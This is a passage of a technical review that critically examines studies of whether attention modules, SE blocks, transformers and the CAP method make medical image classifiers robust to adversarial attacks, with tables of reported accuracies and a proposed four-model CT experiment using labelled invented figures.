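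Attention gave its best result on skin images. At ε = 0.00125, the plain ResNet-50 lost 24% of its accuracy and fell behind the network with attention. At ε = 0.01, the plain network classified nothing correctly, while the one with attention still did better than chance. On retinal images at ε = 0.32, the network with attention was more than 20 times as accurate as the plain one. That ratio doesn't show how large the gain was, since it could mean 60% against 3% or 6% against 0.3%. The abstract's "up to 2700%" has the same weakness, because a modest difference can become a huge percentage when the plain network's accuracy is tiny.

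The paired networks differed in dropout as well as attention. In ResNet-50, only the version with attention had 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the features at each training step. In InceptionResNetV2, Wasserman describes dropout only in the version without attention. The network with dropout did better in all three comparisons with a clear difference. Dropout may not be the cause, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of attention. A proper comparison would use the same dropout in both versions.

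The heat maps did not predict robustness either. The InceptionResNetV2 chest X-ray classifiers with attention had especially focused Grad-CAM maps, but attention made them easier to fool. For the ResNet-50 skin classifiers, the maps stayed the same under attack even though the plain network's accuracy fell to zero.

### Why 80.5% accuracy at a huge budget is suspicious

Both ResNet-50 pneumothorax classifiers had an accuracy of 80.5% at ε = 0.32. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this budget lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 82 grey levels out of 255, and no undefended network should remain accurate under such an attack. PGD cut the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' plain ResNet-50 to 0.6% at only 0.3/255, on pneumothorax X-rays from the same collection. Finlayson and colleagues built a similar classifier in 2018, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero at ε = 0.02.

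The pixel scale may be part of the explanation. TensorFlow's standard preprocessing keeps pixel values on a scale about 255 units wide for ResNet-50 but rescales them to between −1 and 1 for InceptionResNetV2. If Wasserman used these defaults, an ε of 0.32 would be about a third of a grey level for ResNet-50. This would also help explain why the InceptionResNetV2 pneumothorax classifier with attention fell below chance at ε values just above 0.00125, less than a two-hundredth of 0.32. But the scale can't be the whole explanation, because a change of about a third of a grey level was enough to defeat the network that Ma and colleagues attacked.

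Another possible explanation for the shared 80.5% accuracy is that 80.5% of the X-rays in the test set are healthy and the attack made both networks label every X-ray healthy. Wasserman plots the accuracy curves on an axis that runs only from 80% to 90%, so even before the attack, the networks would have been less than ten points more accurate than if they had labeled every X-ray healthy.

Wasserman doesn't report the test set's class balance, sensitivity or specificity, so a reader can't confirm that the networks labelled every X-ray healthy. Ma and colleagues' X-ray classifier was 94% accurate on clean images but had an AUC of only 0.61, not far above chance. Even if the networks did label every X-ray healthy, the attack still failed, because a successful white-box attack should also turn healthy X-rays into false alarms. The pneumothorax results for ResNet-50 are therefore no evidence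 that either version is robust. They also don't support Wasserman's suggestion that the attention version would do better at still larger budgets.

### CBAM and pruning, tested by transfer

Chen, Zhao and Chen (2021) reported the largest gains, in *Enhancing adversarial defense for medical image analysis systems with pruning and attention*. They started with ResNet-34, a 34-layer network first trained on photographs, and added CBAM or other attention modules. They also tried pruning, removing the smallest 20% of the convolutional layers' weights. The two changes target distracting texture and oversized networks, which Ma and colleagues had proposed as the causes of fragility.

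The table shows PGD success rates on three kinds of image, where lower is better. BAM, the bottleneck attention module, is related to CBAM but usually sits between a network's main stages instead of inside every block.

| Network | Clean accuracy, X-ray | PGD success, X-ray | PGD success, retina | PGD success, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-34 | 88.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning only | 81.7% | 89.0% | 67.9% | 97.2% |
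| BAM | 87.1% | 46.8% | 81.6% | 69.0% |
| Self-attention | 89.7% | 37.6% | 46.3% | 72.1% |
| CBAM | 91.9% | 25.5% | 37.2% | 48.6% |
| CBAM and pruning | 86.2% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 47.6% |

Chen and colleagues computed every attack on the plain ResNet-34, kept only the images that fooled it, and then showed those images to the other networks. As they explain, the plain network's 100% attack success rate is a result of how they chose the images. It would be 100% even if the original attack had worked on only one image in ten. The fall from 100% to 22.8%, which the abstract presents as a "defense rate" of 77.18%, is therefore weaker evidence of a strong defence than it appears.

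The attention networks were tested only on adversarial examples made for a different network. Chen and colleagues chose ResNet-34 as the source because attacks transfer better between similar networks. This is a sensible way to simulate an attacker who lacks the hospital's model, but the experiment didn't test an attacker who has the model and can compute gradients through CBAM. The paper gives a step size for PGD but no perturbation budget, so readers can't tell how large the changes to the images were.

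Another flaw of the success rate is that it can make an inaccurate network look robust. When Chen and colleagues pruned 60% of the weights from their X-ray classifier, its clean accuracy fell to 26.8%, but FGSM's success rate against it was only 26.1%, slightly lower than against the CBAM network (27.1%). If success means a wrong answer, the pruned network classified about 74% of the attacked images correctly, far more than it did of the clean images.

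One likely explanation is that the broken network nearly always gave the same class, and that class was common among the images that had fooled the original network. PGD, which would have produced a different selection of images, succeeded against the broken network 88.7% of the time. A low success rate in this study can therefore reflect the selection of images as well as the network's robustness.

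Pruning added little to CBAM. On X-rays, it lowered PGD success by 2.6 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Chen and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for several such differences, including 0.0006 for this one. A small p-value can show that two networks responded differently to the transferred images, but not that either would resist an attack designed for it.

### The missing control

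The study needed to test the same stored adversarial images on a second plain ResNet-34, trained on the same data with a different random seed. Any drop in the attack's success rate below 100% would measure how much the attack weakens just from moving to another network. CBAM's 25.5% would be a small improvement against transferred attacks if PGD succeeded 30% of the time on this second network, but a large one if it succeeded 85% of the time.

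The control might well have favoured CBAM. Finlayson and colleagues computed PGD attacks on one ResNet-50 and transferred them to a second, independently trained one. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0.01% on retinal images, from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays, and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin images. The attack settings differed from those in the CBAM study, so these figures can't replace the control, but they make it unlikely that a change of seed explains the whole drop.

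A change of architecture is a more serious rival explanation. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, transferred attacks cut the AUC of pretrained chest X-ray networks from 0.78 to 0.31 when they were crafted on a network with the same architecture, and to 0.50 when they were crafted on one with a different architecture. On retinal images, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 with the same architecture and to 0.24 with a different one. None of these networks had a defence, and some resisted the attacks better only because their architecture differed from that of the network used to craft them.

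Starting weights also affect how well attacks transfer. When the source had been pretrained on photographs but the target had started from random weights, the target's AUC on X-rays fell only from 0.75 to 0.63, even though the two had the same architecture. Adding CBAM to a pretrained ResNet-34 changes both the architecture and the starting weights, because it inserts untrained layers that rescale the features in every block. After training, the network may differ considerably from the plain one. BAM usually changes a network in fewer places, and attacks transferred to the BAM network more often than to the CBAM network on all three kinds of image. CBAM may resist attacks, but the results fit equally well with the CBAM network just being less similar to the source.

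A second useful control would therefore be an undefended network that differs from ResNet-34 about as much as the CBAM version does. For example, the researchers could replace each CBAM with a small ordinary convolution that has a similar number of weights but no gates. If attacks transferred equally badly to that network, the CBAM version's resistance to them could not be attributed to the gates.

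Even a large gain that remained after both controls would apply only to attackers without access to the model. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that adversarial photographs did not readily transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, which suggested that combining the two might make a good defence. The combination still failed against a white-box attack that blended gradients from both.

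### Evidence from whole transformers

Some results for complete transformers are more encouraging. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tested several designs against attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Standard vision transformers, and hybrids that combine a transformer with convolutional layers, resisted attacks better than convolutional networks did. But a transformer also differs from a convolutional network in how it divides the image, how it normalises features and usually how it is trained, so the result doesn't show what attention contributes by itself. *Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2022) warns against applying such findings directly to medical images, which have different patterns and textures.

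*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) supports that warning. It compares four compact models that all use attention, on seven sets of small medical images. Accuracy fell sharply for every model under both FGSM and PGD. ZACH-ViT had the best average rank under FGSM, while ABMIL, which uses attention weights to combine information from different parts of an image, ranked last under FGSM but first under PGD. The paper concludes that design choices that help with clean and corrupted images do not by themselves "resolve white-box robustness". The comparison includes no similar models without attention, so it can't show whether attention made the models more or less robust.

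### What to expect from a module alone

A developer who adds an attention module to an ordinarily trained CT classifier should treat the result as undefended. Under direct PGD attacks, CBAM's best accuracy was 12.6%, and more attack steps reduced it to 2.8%. Soft attention had one clear success, on skin images, but that comparison also changed the dropout. The largest gains were in the pruning study and appeared only under transferred attacks. Those gains may hold against an attacker who has to guess at the model, and running the missing control would be an easy way to check.

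The evidence doesn't show that attention modules are generally harmful either. In Chen and colleagues' study, CBAM raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points on chest X-rays and lowered it by 1.6 points on skin images. A developer might therefore reasonably keep a module that improves accuracy on validation patients. That module could still raise or lower robustness, and one that helps ResNet-50 may hurt another network on the same task. For CT, the most informative next experiment would be a direct attack on matched networks with and without the module, at budgets small enough that the plain network still classifies some scans correctly.

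## Attention modules combined with adversarial training

An attention module that fails to protect an ordinarily trained network might still help an adversarially trained one. In experiments on photographs, adding a module to an adversarially trained network has had effects ranging from a loss of 3.9 percentage points of robust accuracy to a gain of about two. Adversarial training itself usually adds tens of points, so the module's benefit is small at best. The evidence on CT is too incomplete for even a rough estimate.

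### Lung CT with channel and spatial attention

The most direct CT study comes from Obaid and Alazawi (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Attention Integrated Transfer Learning*. They added channel and spatial attention to MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network designed for phones, and trained it on 3,451 lung CT images labelled normal, benign or malignant. Adversarial examples with ε = 4/255 formed part of the training data. One version of the classifier apparently trained on FFGSM, a one-step attack, and the other on L2 PGD with seven steps of 1/255. (FFGSM usually means FGSM with a random start, as Wong and colleagues used it.) The abstract gives these accuracies:

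| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFGSM | 86% | 78% | 8 points |
| L2 PGD | 95% | 86% | 9 points |

The drop for L2 PGD is slightly larger, even as a share of clean accuracy (9.5% against 9.3%), although the abstract describes it as smaller. The difference hardly matters, because if a fifth of the images formed the test set, one percentage point would be about seven images.

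Even a smaller drop wouldn't have shown that L2 training was stronger, because each version faced a different attack. The abstract gives a single ε for both attacks, and the step size suggests that the L2 budget was that small, since seven steps of 1/255 can't move an image more than 7/255 from its starting point. As the earlier comparison of norms showed, an L2 attack at 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image is more than 200 times smaller than an L∞ attack with the same ε.

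Training on changes that small is close to ordinary training, which would explain why the L2 version kept 95% clean accuracy. Its nine-point drop is a bad sign, because such a tiny change should barely affect a defended classifier. A fair comparison would test both versions against the same L∞ attack at the same budget.

Obaid and Alazawi report that attention saves "up to 9% in performance" compared with models without it. The abstract doesn't give accuracies for the models without attention, or state whether they had adversarial training or whether the 9% refers to clean or attacked images. If those models had only ordinary training, the gain would reflect both attention and adversarial training.

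The abstract also omits other details needed to judge the result, including the source of the images, the number of patients and the number of training runs. It describes the data set as "stratified", which normally means that each class makes up the same proportion of the training and test sets, but slices from one patient can still end up in both.

The abstract reports F1 scores above 0.90 for every class on clean images, but this can't be true of the version with 86% accuracy. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. If every class has an F1 above 0.90, overall accuracy must also be above 90%.

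The 78% under FFGSM is also weak evidence of robustness, because a classifier can resist a one-step attack and still fail under stronger ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) used the same basic network, a plain MobileNetV2. They trained it on skin images with ten-step PGD at 2/255, then attacked it at 4/255. It kept 66.4% accuracy under FGSM, 19.9% under 20-step PGD, and 0.15% under a reduced version of AutoAttack (APGD-CE and Square Attack). Testing at twice the training budget made the task harder, but the FGSM result alone would not have revealed how far accuracy fell under the stronger attacks, and the CT classifier with attention could be just as fragile.

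### SE blocks on photographs

Three studies of photograph classifiers make the missing comparison for SE blocks by adversarially training networks with and without them. The table shows the effect of adding the blocks, in percentage points. The test budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The reduction ratio, r, sets the size of the block's middle layer.

| Study | Network and images | r | Attack in training | Attack in testing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
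|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Large residual network, CIFAR-10 | 16 | PGD, with TRADES | PGD, 20 steps | −0.91 | −0.62 |
| Peng and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 16 | PGD | AutoAttack | +1.15 | +0.51 |
| Peng and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | PGD | AutoAttack | +2.93 | +0.75 |
| Peng and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 | One step | PGD, 10 steps | +1.78 | +2.05 |
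| Mao and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Not given | PGD | AutoAttack | +1.58 | −1.34 |
| Mao and colleagues | ResNet-101, ImageNet | Not given | PGD | AutoAttack | +1.60 | −3.86 |

Clean accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, but robust accuracy rose in only three. A developer who checked only clean accuracy could therefore add a block that makes the classifier easier to attack.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 5,000 photographs. With that many, sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 1.9 points between two networks if their errors were independent. The loss for ResNet-50 is within that range, but ResNet-101's is well outside it. However, the paper reports only one result per network, so we can't tell how much either figure would change if the networks were trained again.

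The gain on ImageNet is better supported. Peng and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 whose proportions and first layers they had already redesigned, and they trained each version three times. SE blocks raised the network's accuracy under PGD from 34.9% (standard deviation 0.3 points) to 36.4% (standard deviation 0.2 points).

### Why the results disagree

Peng and colleagues suspected that the reduction ratio mattered, because Huang and colleagues had tested ordinary SE blocks only at r = 16. They trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with six different ratios. AutoAttack accuracy was about 0.75 points above the plain network's at ratios of 2, 4 and 8, and 0.5 points above it at 16, but 0.2 points below it at 32 and 0.9 points below it at 64. Compressing the channels too much does seem to reduce robustness. At r = 64, a layer with 160 channels computes all 160 gates from two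 or three numbers.

But the ratio can't explain the whole disagreement, since r = 16 helped this network and hurt the one that Huang and colleagues used. They also found that their modified block, which has an extra skip connection around it, raised PGD accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points at ratios from 16 to 64. So even a high ratio can be harmless if the block can't suppress a channel completely.

The ratio is an even weaker explanation for the ImageNet results. The block usually goes at the end of the residual branch, but Peng and colleagues put theirs directly after the 3 × 3 convolution, where ResNet-50 has a quarter as many channels. In the first stage, their block with r = 4 reduces 64 channels to 16 numbers, and a standard block with r = 16 also produces 16 numbers, from 256 channels. If Mao and colleagues used the standard block, the middle layers of both teams' blocks were the same width,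 and the block's position is a more likely cause than the ratio.

The gains don't come from extra weights either. Adding SE blocks to Huang and colleagues' network increased its weights from 265 million to 296 million, but the network became less robust.

Peng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 are evidence against another possible explanation, that weak attacks make SE blocks look better than they are. Saturated gates can hide gradients, and the largest gain in the table comes from ten-step PGD, while both ImageNet losses come from AutoAttack. But in the CIFAR-10 tests, blocks with r = 4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points under 20-step PGD and 0.75 points under AutoAttack. If the gain had come mainly from hidden gradients, it should have shrunk much more under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients.

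When differences are tiny, the choice of attack can determine whether a variant looks better or worse. Huang and colleagues' variant with the block before the convolutions lost 0.18 points under PGD but gained 0.25 under a 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack. None of the three studies included an attack aimed at the gates, so all their figures for SE networks could be somewhat too high.

The training recipe is harder to rule out. Peng and colleagues used fast one-step training for the ImageNet comparison, and their plain ResNet-50 reached only 56.1% clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues' reached 65.1% after 90 epochs. An SE block may help an undertrained network but encourage overfitting in one that has trained for longer. Nobody has tested this by training the same SE network both ways.

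These experiments suggest that a developer who wants an SE block in a CT classifier could start with r = 4, place it after the 3 × 3 convolution, and keep it only if it doesn't lower robust accuracy on validation patients. The experiments don't cover spatial attention, which CBAM and the lung CT classifier also use. Most of the gains are around one or two points, too small to detect reliably in a test set of 50 patients.

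### Transformers under the same training

Vision transformers use self-attention throughout, so they might show a larger effect. In Mao and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, an adversarially trained small transformer kept 39.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.9% for a ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy. Their training also differed, so the gap may not be due to self-attention. The transformer trained for 300 epochs with a different optimiser, averaged weights and images made by blending two photographs, while the ResNet trained for 90 epochs with only random crops and flips.

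Bai and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they matched the size of the two networks and used the same optimiser, training settings and augmentation. The gap in adversarial robustness then disappeared. Peng and colleagues list AutoAttack scores of 35.50% for the transformer and 35.51% for a ResNet-50 with GELU, a smooth replacement for ReLU. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) also notes that the transformers' advantage shrinks when convolutional networks get similar training.

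The training recipe can affect robust accuracy as much as the architecture does. Bai and colleagues' transformer and Mao and colleagues' have the same architecture, but their robust accuracy differs by 3.7 points, almost as much as the 4.3 points between Mao and colleagues' transformer and their ResNet-50. Swin-B, a larger transformer that computes attention within small windows, scored 38.6% with an earlier recipe and 47.4% with Mao and colleagues' recipe.

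Comparing networks trained with identical settings can be unfair, because the settings may suit only some of them. Peng and colleagues applied one fast training recipe to many networks and tested them with ten-step PGD. ResNet-50 scored 30.4%, a small Swin transformer 18.5%, and ConvNeXt-T 10.5%. They attribute the low scores to unsuitable optimisers, learning rates and augmentation. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows much of its layout from transformers but has no self-attention. With a recipe designed for it, ConvNeXt-T reached 41.6% under the stronger AutoAttack test.

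Classifiers don't need self-attention to rank among the most robust on photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard in February 2025. They included large and medium versions of both Swin, which uses self-attention, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without it.

Medical comparisons are fewer and much less reliable. Neethunath and colleagues adversarially trained five convolutional networks on skin images, using the same settings for each. Their study included no transformer. These are the accuracies after training, with attacks at 4/255:

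| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | APGD-CE and Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.15% |

Neethunath and colleagues conclude that transformer-inspired designs such as ConvNeXt have an architectural advantage. However, ConvNeXt has no attention modules, so attention can't explain its performance. EfficientNet-B2, which uses attention in its squeeze-and-excitation (SE) blocks, came fourth.

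Most of the other networks seem to have trained badly. Three of them were 15 to 34 points more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, even though an attack shouldn't raise accuracy. They may have learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, since the attack uses that label to compute it. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 also had AUCs below 0.5 on clean images, which is worse than guessing. With only one run per network, the table mainly shows which designs worked with this particular training recipe.

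*Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a skin disease study, included a vision transformer. Before adversarial training, the transformer was less accurate under attack than ResNet-50 and VGG16. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on adversarial images from 27.6% to 90.0%. PGD was the only attack, so the 90.0% is an upper limit on its robustness. The result still shows that a transformer's weakness before adversarial training does not reliably predict its performance afterwards.

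Robustness alone is not a good reason for a CT developer to switch to a transformer. The developer would do better to choose the network that works best on clean validation scans and spend the time tuning its adversarial training.

### A four-model experiment for CT

A CT team can test whether an attention module helps on its own task by comparing the four matched models described earlier: a plain network and one with attention, each trained with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training should use the same PGD attack and the threat model's perturbation budget for both networks. The team should then attack all four models with the same AutoAttack settings, and also run an attack aimed at the gates of the two attention models.

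The plain network should have about as many weights as the one with attention. Standard SE blocks add roughly 10% to ResNet-50's weights. Making every layer of the plain network about 5% wider adds a similar number, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. Both networks should also get the same amount of tuning. If the team tries ten learning rates for the attention network and one for the plain network, any difference in results may come from the learning rate.

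Five-fold cross-validation, which Balli and colleagues used in their phantom study, is a practical way to repeat the experiment. A CT team could divide its patients into five folds and train all four models five times, each time with a new random seed and a different fold kept for testing. This takes 20 training runs and tests each model on every patient once. Each run also needs separate validation patients, drawn from the other four folds, for choosing settings and checkpoints.

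The following results are invented. They are averages over five folds, and the last column gives the budget at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Budget for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ordinary training | 88.0% | 0.0% | 0.20/255 |
| Attention, ordinary training | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.22/255 |
| Plain, adversarial training | 82.0% | 61.0% | 5.0/255 |
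| Attention, adversarial training | 83.0% | 62.5% | 5.3/255 |

For a team that has already decided on adversarial training, the figure that matters is the difference between the last two models, here 1.5 points. The interaction answers a more general question, whether the module helps more with adversarial training than without it:

interaction = (62.5 − 61.0) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 1.5 points

The test can't show whether attention works only in combination with adversarial training, because both ordinary models had already reached zero accuracy at 4/255, which would hide any difference between them. The last column avoids this problem by giving the budget needed to bring accuracy down to 50%. With attention, that budget was 10% larger under ordinary training and 6% larger under adversarial training. By that measure, the module helped a little in both cases, and adversarial training didn't make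 it more useful.

The average also doesn't show how much the folds vary. If the gain from attention under adversarial training were 3.1, −0.4, 2.2, 0.6 and 2.0 points in the five folds, the mean would be 1.5, but the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 3.2, so the module might have no effect. The uncertainty would be somewhat larger than this interval suggests, because the folds share most of their training patients. With the same spread, it would take about ten independent comparisons to narrow the interval to one point either side of the mean. Collecting data from more patients would therefore be more useful than repeatedly training on the same ones.

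An attention module may instead raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, as Mao and colleagues found with SE blocks. Developers can get a similar tradeoff without a module by lowering β in TRADES, which puts less weight on resisting attacks. To test whether the module improves on this, they can train both designs at several values of β and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. The module is worth keeping if the network with it is more robust than the one without it at the same clean accuracy.

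## Guiding attention with anatomy and adding noise to it

An attention module normally learns which parts of a scan to emphasise using only the training images. Some researchers have used anatomy to guide the module, and others have added random noise to the attention weights so that an attacker can't predict them. The main anatomical method, Contour Attention Preserving (CAP), uses the outline of the lungs, and its results under attack on CT are unusually detailed. The evidence for random noise comes mostly from X-rays, skin images, retinal images and photographs, with one set of results on abdominal CT.

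### How CAP uses the outline of the lungs

*Toward Robust Diagnosis* applies CAP to vision transformers that classify chest CT slices as COVID-19 or not. The disease lies inside the lungs, yet a network trained with TRADES responded strongly to the spine. CAP is meant to direct attention to the lungs without anyone having to outline them.

CAP starts by making a smoothed copy of each slice with a self-guided filter, which flattens small fluctuations but keeps strong edges. In every 5 × 5 square of pixels, the filter replaces each pixel value x with

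a · x + (1 − a) · m, where a = v / (v + t)

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the pixels in the square, and t is a constant set to 0.003. Each pixel belongs to 25 overlapping squares, so the filter averages their results.

Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 in a lung window 1,500 HU wide. Scanner noise of 15 HU has a variance of 0.0001, so a is about 0.03 and the filter removes 97% of the noise. Where lung at −650 HU meets chest wall at 40 HU, the variance is about 0.053 and a is 0.95, so the edge survives almost unchanged. A patchy haze that varies by 60 HU keeps only about a third of its variation. Radiologists call these hazy patches ground glass, and they are a typical sign of COVID-19. The filtered slice shows the lungs' outline clearly but has lost some of the evidence of disease, so CAP doesn't use it as an ordinary training image.

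Instead, the filtered slice helps to determine a small change to the network's attention weights. At each training step, CAP copies the network and computes this quantity for the copy:

S = cross-entropy on the original slice − β · KL(original, filtered)

The KL term measures how much the copy's predictions differ between the original and filtered slices. CAP finds the change in the attention weights that raises S fastest. This change makes the network worse at diagnosing the original slice but keeps its predictions for the two versions close. Like adversarial weight perturbation, CAP adds the change to the real network for a single update, but it changes only the attention layers and does so before computing the adversarial examples. CAP also mixes a little of the network's prediction for the filtered slice into the training label.

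The last part is a mixed loss. Where TRADES uses the KL divergence both to find the attack and to update the weights, CAP keeps KL for the attack but updates the weights with squared error:

SE(p, q) = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Squared error can't exceed 2, so a few badly misclassified slices can't dominate an update. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on the clean slice and 0.01 on the attacked one, the squared error is 1.6, while the KL divergence is 3.8 and keeps growing as the second probability approaches zero. But squared error works poorly for generating the attack, because its gradient is almost zero once the network is nearly certain of its answer.

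### Results on COVID-19 slices

The main experiment used 2,481 lung-window CT slices from Brazil, about 497 of them for testing. It compared CAP with other kinds of adversarial training on two small transformers: Visformer, which includes convolutional layers, and DeiT, which has a more standard design. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the intensity range (an L∞ limit), or 47 HU if the window was 1,500 HU wide. The table compares CAP with some of the main alternatives.

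| Network | Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visformer | PGD | 84.51% | 79.28% | 79.28% |
| Visformer | TRADES | 88.73% | 77.67% | 74.25% |
| Visformer | Friendly adversarial training | 92.76% | 81.09% | 80.89% |
| Visformer | CAP | 92.96% | 85.92% | 85.92% |
| DeiT | PGD | 91.55% | 81.49% | 81.09% |
| DeiT | TRADES | 94.37% | 82.49% | 82.09% |
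| DeiT | AVmixup | 94.37% | 82.70% | 82.29% |
| DeiT | CAP | 95.57% | 84.31% | 83.70% |

Friendly adversarial training stops each attack soon after it succeeds, and AVmixup trains on blends of clean and attacked images. With Visformer under AutoAttack, CAP beat TRADES by 11.7 points and friendly adversarial training by 5.0. With DeiT, it beat AVmixup by 1.4 points, or seven slices. A different random seed could easily change the result by that much, so the large gain may be specific to Visformer.

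CAP adds little training time. With Visformer, an epoch took 113 seconds, compared with 103 for PGD training, 105 for TRADES and 135 for friendly adversarial training, so 200 epochs of CAP take about 6.3 hours. With DeiT, an epoch took 83 seconds for CAP and 120 for TRADES, which is odd because CAP performs most of the same computation as TRADES and then adds more.

The AutoAttack results need some caution because all the attacks ran for only ten iterations, while AutoAttack's gradient attacks normally run for 100. The Visformer result for one baseline, a variant of TRADES called SCORE, is also suspicious because its clean accuracy (84.51%) and its accuracy under AutoAttack (15.49%) add up to exactly 100%. As with Joel and colleagues' lung nodule classifier, the attack may have reversed every answer, right or wrong, in which case SCORE's robust accuracy would really be zero.

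The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the other AutoAttack figures may also include slices that were misclassified when clean but classified correctly after the attack. CAP misclassified 35 clean slices, so its true robust accuracy could be as low as 78.9%. The same adjustment could lower TRADES to 63.0%, so CAP might still be more robust.

### How much the anatomy contributes

Most of CAP's advantage over TRADES seems to come from the mixed loss, which has nothing to do with lungs. The paper compares different losses on Visformer and, separately, adds CAP's components to TRADES one at a time. These are the results that matter most:

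| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 88.73% | 77.67% |
| TRADES with the mixed loss | 91.95% | 84.31% |
| CAP without the mixed loss, from the comparison of losses | 86.72% | 58.35% |
| CAP without the mixed loss, from the comparison of components | 90.14% | 83.50% |
| Full CAP | 92.96% | 85.92% |

Under PGD, TRADES classified 386 test slices correctly and full CAP classified 427. The mixed loss alone raised the TRADES count to 419, which accounts for 33 of the 41 extra slices. The lung outline and the weight noise together account for the other eight.

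The two results for CAP without the mixed loss differ by 25 points under PGD, though they appear to describe the same method on the same slices. If 58.35% is right, the anatomical part made the network much easier to attack, and the mixed loss reversed this. If 83.50% is right, the anatomical part helped almost as much as the loss did. The two figures might also come from separate training runs, in which case the variation between runs is several times larger than the gains being compared. Several runs of each version would settle this.

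It is also unclear how such small weight noise could help as much as reported. CAP limits the noise with a factor γ of 0.0001, so the attention weights move by at most 0.01% of their overall size unless a separate step size is greater than 1. That is a fiftieth of the 0.5% used earlier to illustrate weight perturbation, yet in the comparison of components, this part of CAP is credited with 19 extra slices under PGD.

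The saliency maps don't resolve the matter. On attacked slices, CAP's maps trace the edge of the lungs more sharply than those of the other methods. This suggests the network learned the outline, but the outline does not distinguish COVID-19 from a healthy lung.

### Scans from other countries

CAP did poorly on attacked scans from elsewhere. The paper assembled COVID19-C, a test set of 1,747 slices from patients in ten countries, and attacked them with ten-step PGD at 8/255. These are the accuracies for networks trained on the Brazilian slices:

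| Test slices | TRADES | CAP |
|---|---|---|
| China | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| Russia | 45.7% | 50.6% |
| Iran | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| Several countries | 47.4% | 54.0% |
| Average | 46.6% | 49.6% |

The test set has 874 slices with COVID-19 and 873 without, so a model that always predicts COVID-19 would score 50% overall, even under attack. CAP's average is no better, and with DeiT it fell to 45.7%. All these accuracies were measured under attack, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from the attack and how much from the unfamiliar scans. If the 8:2 split of the Brazilian data separated slices instead of patients, patient leakage could also make the drop look larger than it is.

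Averaged across 15 kinds of artificial image damage, such as noise and blur, CAP had an error rate of 22.4%, compared with 25.1% for adversarial weight perturbation. With PGD added, the rates were 36.5% and 41.4%. A developer could reasonably expect CAP to tolerate poor image quality somewhat better, but couldn't assume it would be robust at a new hospital.

### A change of window

Another experiment tested grading of infection severity on MosMed, a set of 1,110 chest scans. The five grades run from healthy to critical, according to how much of the lung is infected. In the lung window used for training, CAP scored 93.3% on clean images and 85.6% under attack, compared with 94.3% and 79.7% for TRADES.

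The paper then tested the same networks on the same kind of scan in a mediastinal window, which suits the soft tissue between the lungs. Clean accuracy fell to 61.2% for CAP, 26.2% for TRADES and 13.7% for PGD training. On these figures alone, CAP looks far more adaptable.

However, CAP's specificity for the mild grade was 1.4%, so it labelled about 99% of the non-mild scans as mild. Its accuracy and specificity together imply that about 61% of the test images were mild, so a model that labelled every image mild would also score about 61%. The TRADES network similarly labelled almost every image healthy, which was a rarer grade. CAP scored higher because mild was the most common grade.

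CAP's F1 score was 75.9% for the mild grade and 3.0% for healthy patients. The paper cites the mild-grade score as a sign that the network could still tell infected patients from healthy ones, but a model that always answered "mild" would score about 76% on that grade.

This failure is understandable because a mediastinal window turns most of the lung black and hides faint infection. Software can prevent it by applying the training window before the scan reaches the network.

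### Random noise in attention layers

CAP removes its weight noise before deployment. Other defences keep the noise, so the network draws new random values each time it processes an image, which changes its attention. This is meant to make a perturbation fitted to one draw fail on the next, so a fair test has to average gradients over many draws.

Dai, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Improving adversarial robustness of medical imaging systems via adding global attention noise*, add noise to both the image and the network's internal features. They use one version for diseases with clear boundaries and another for diseases with vague ones. They didn't test it on CT. Their abstract reports these accuracies:

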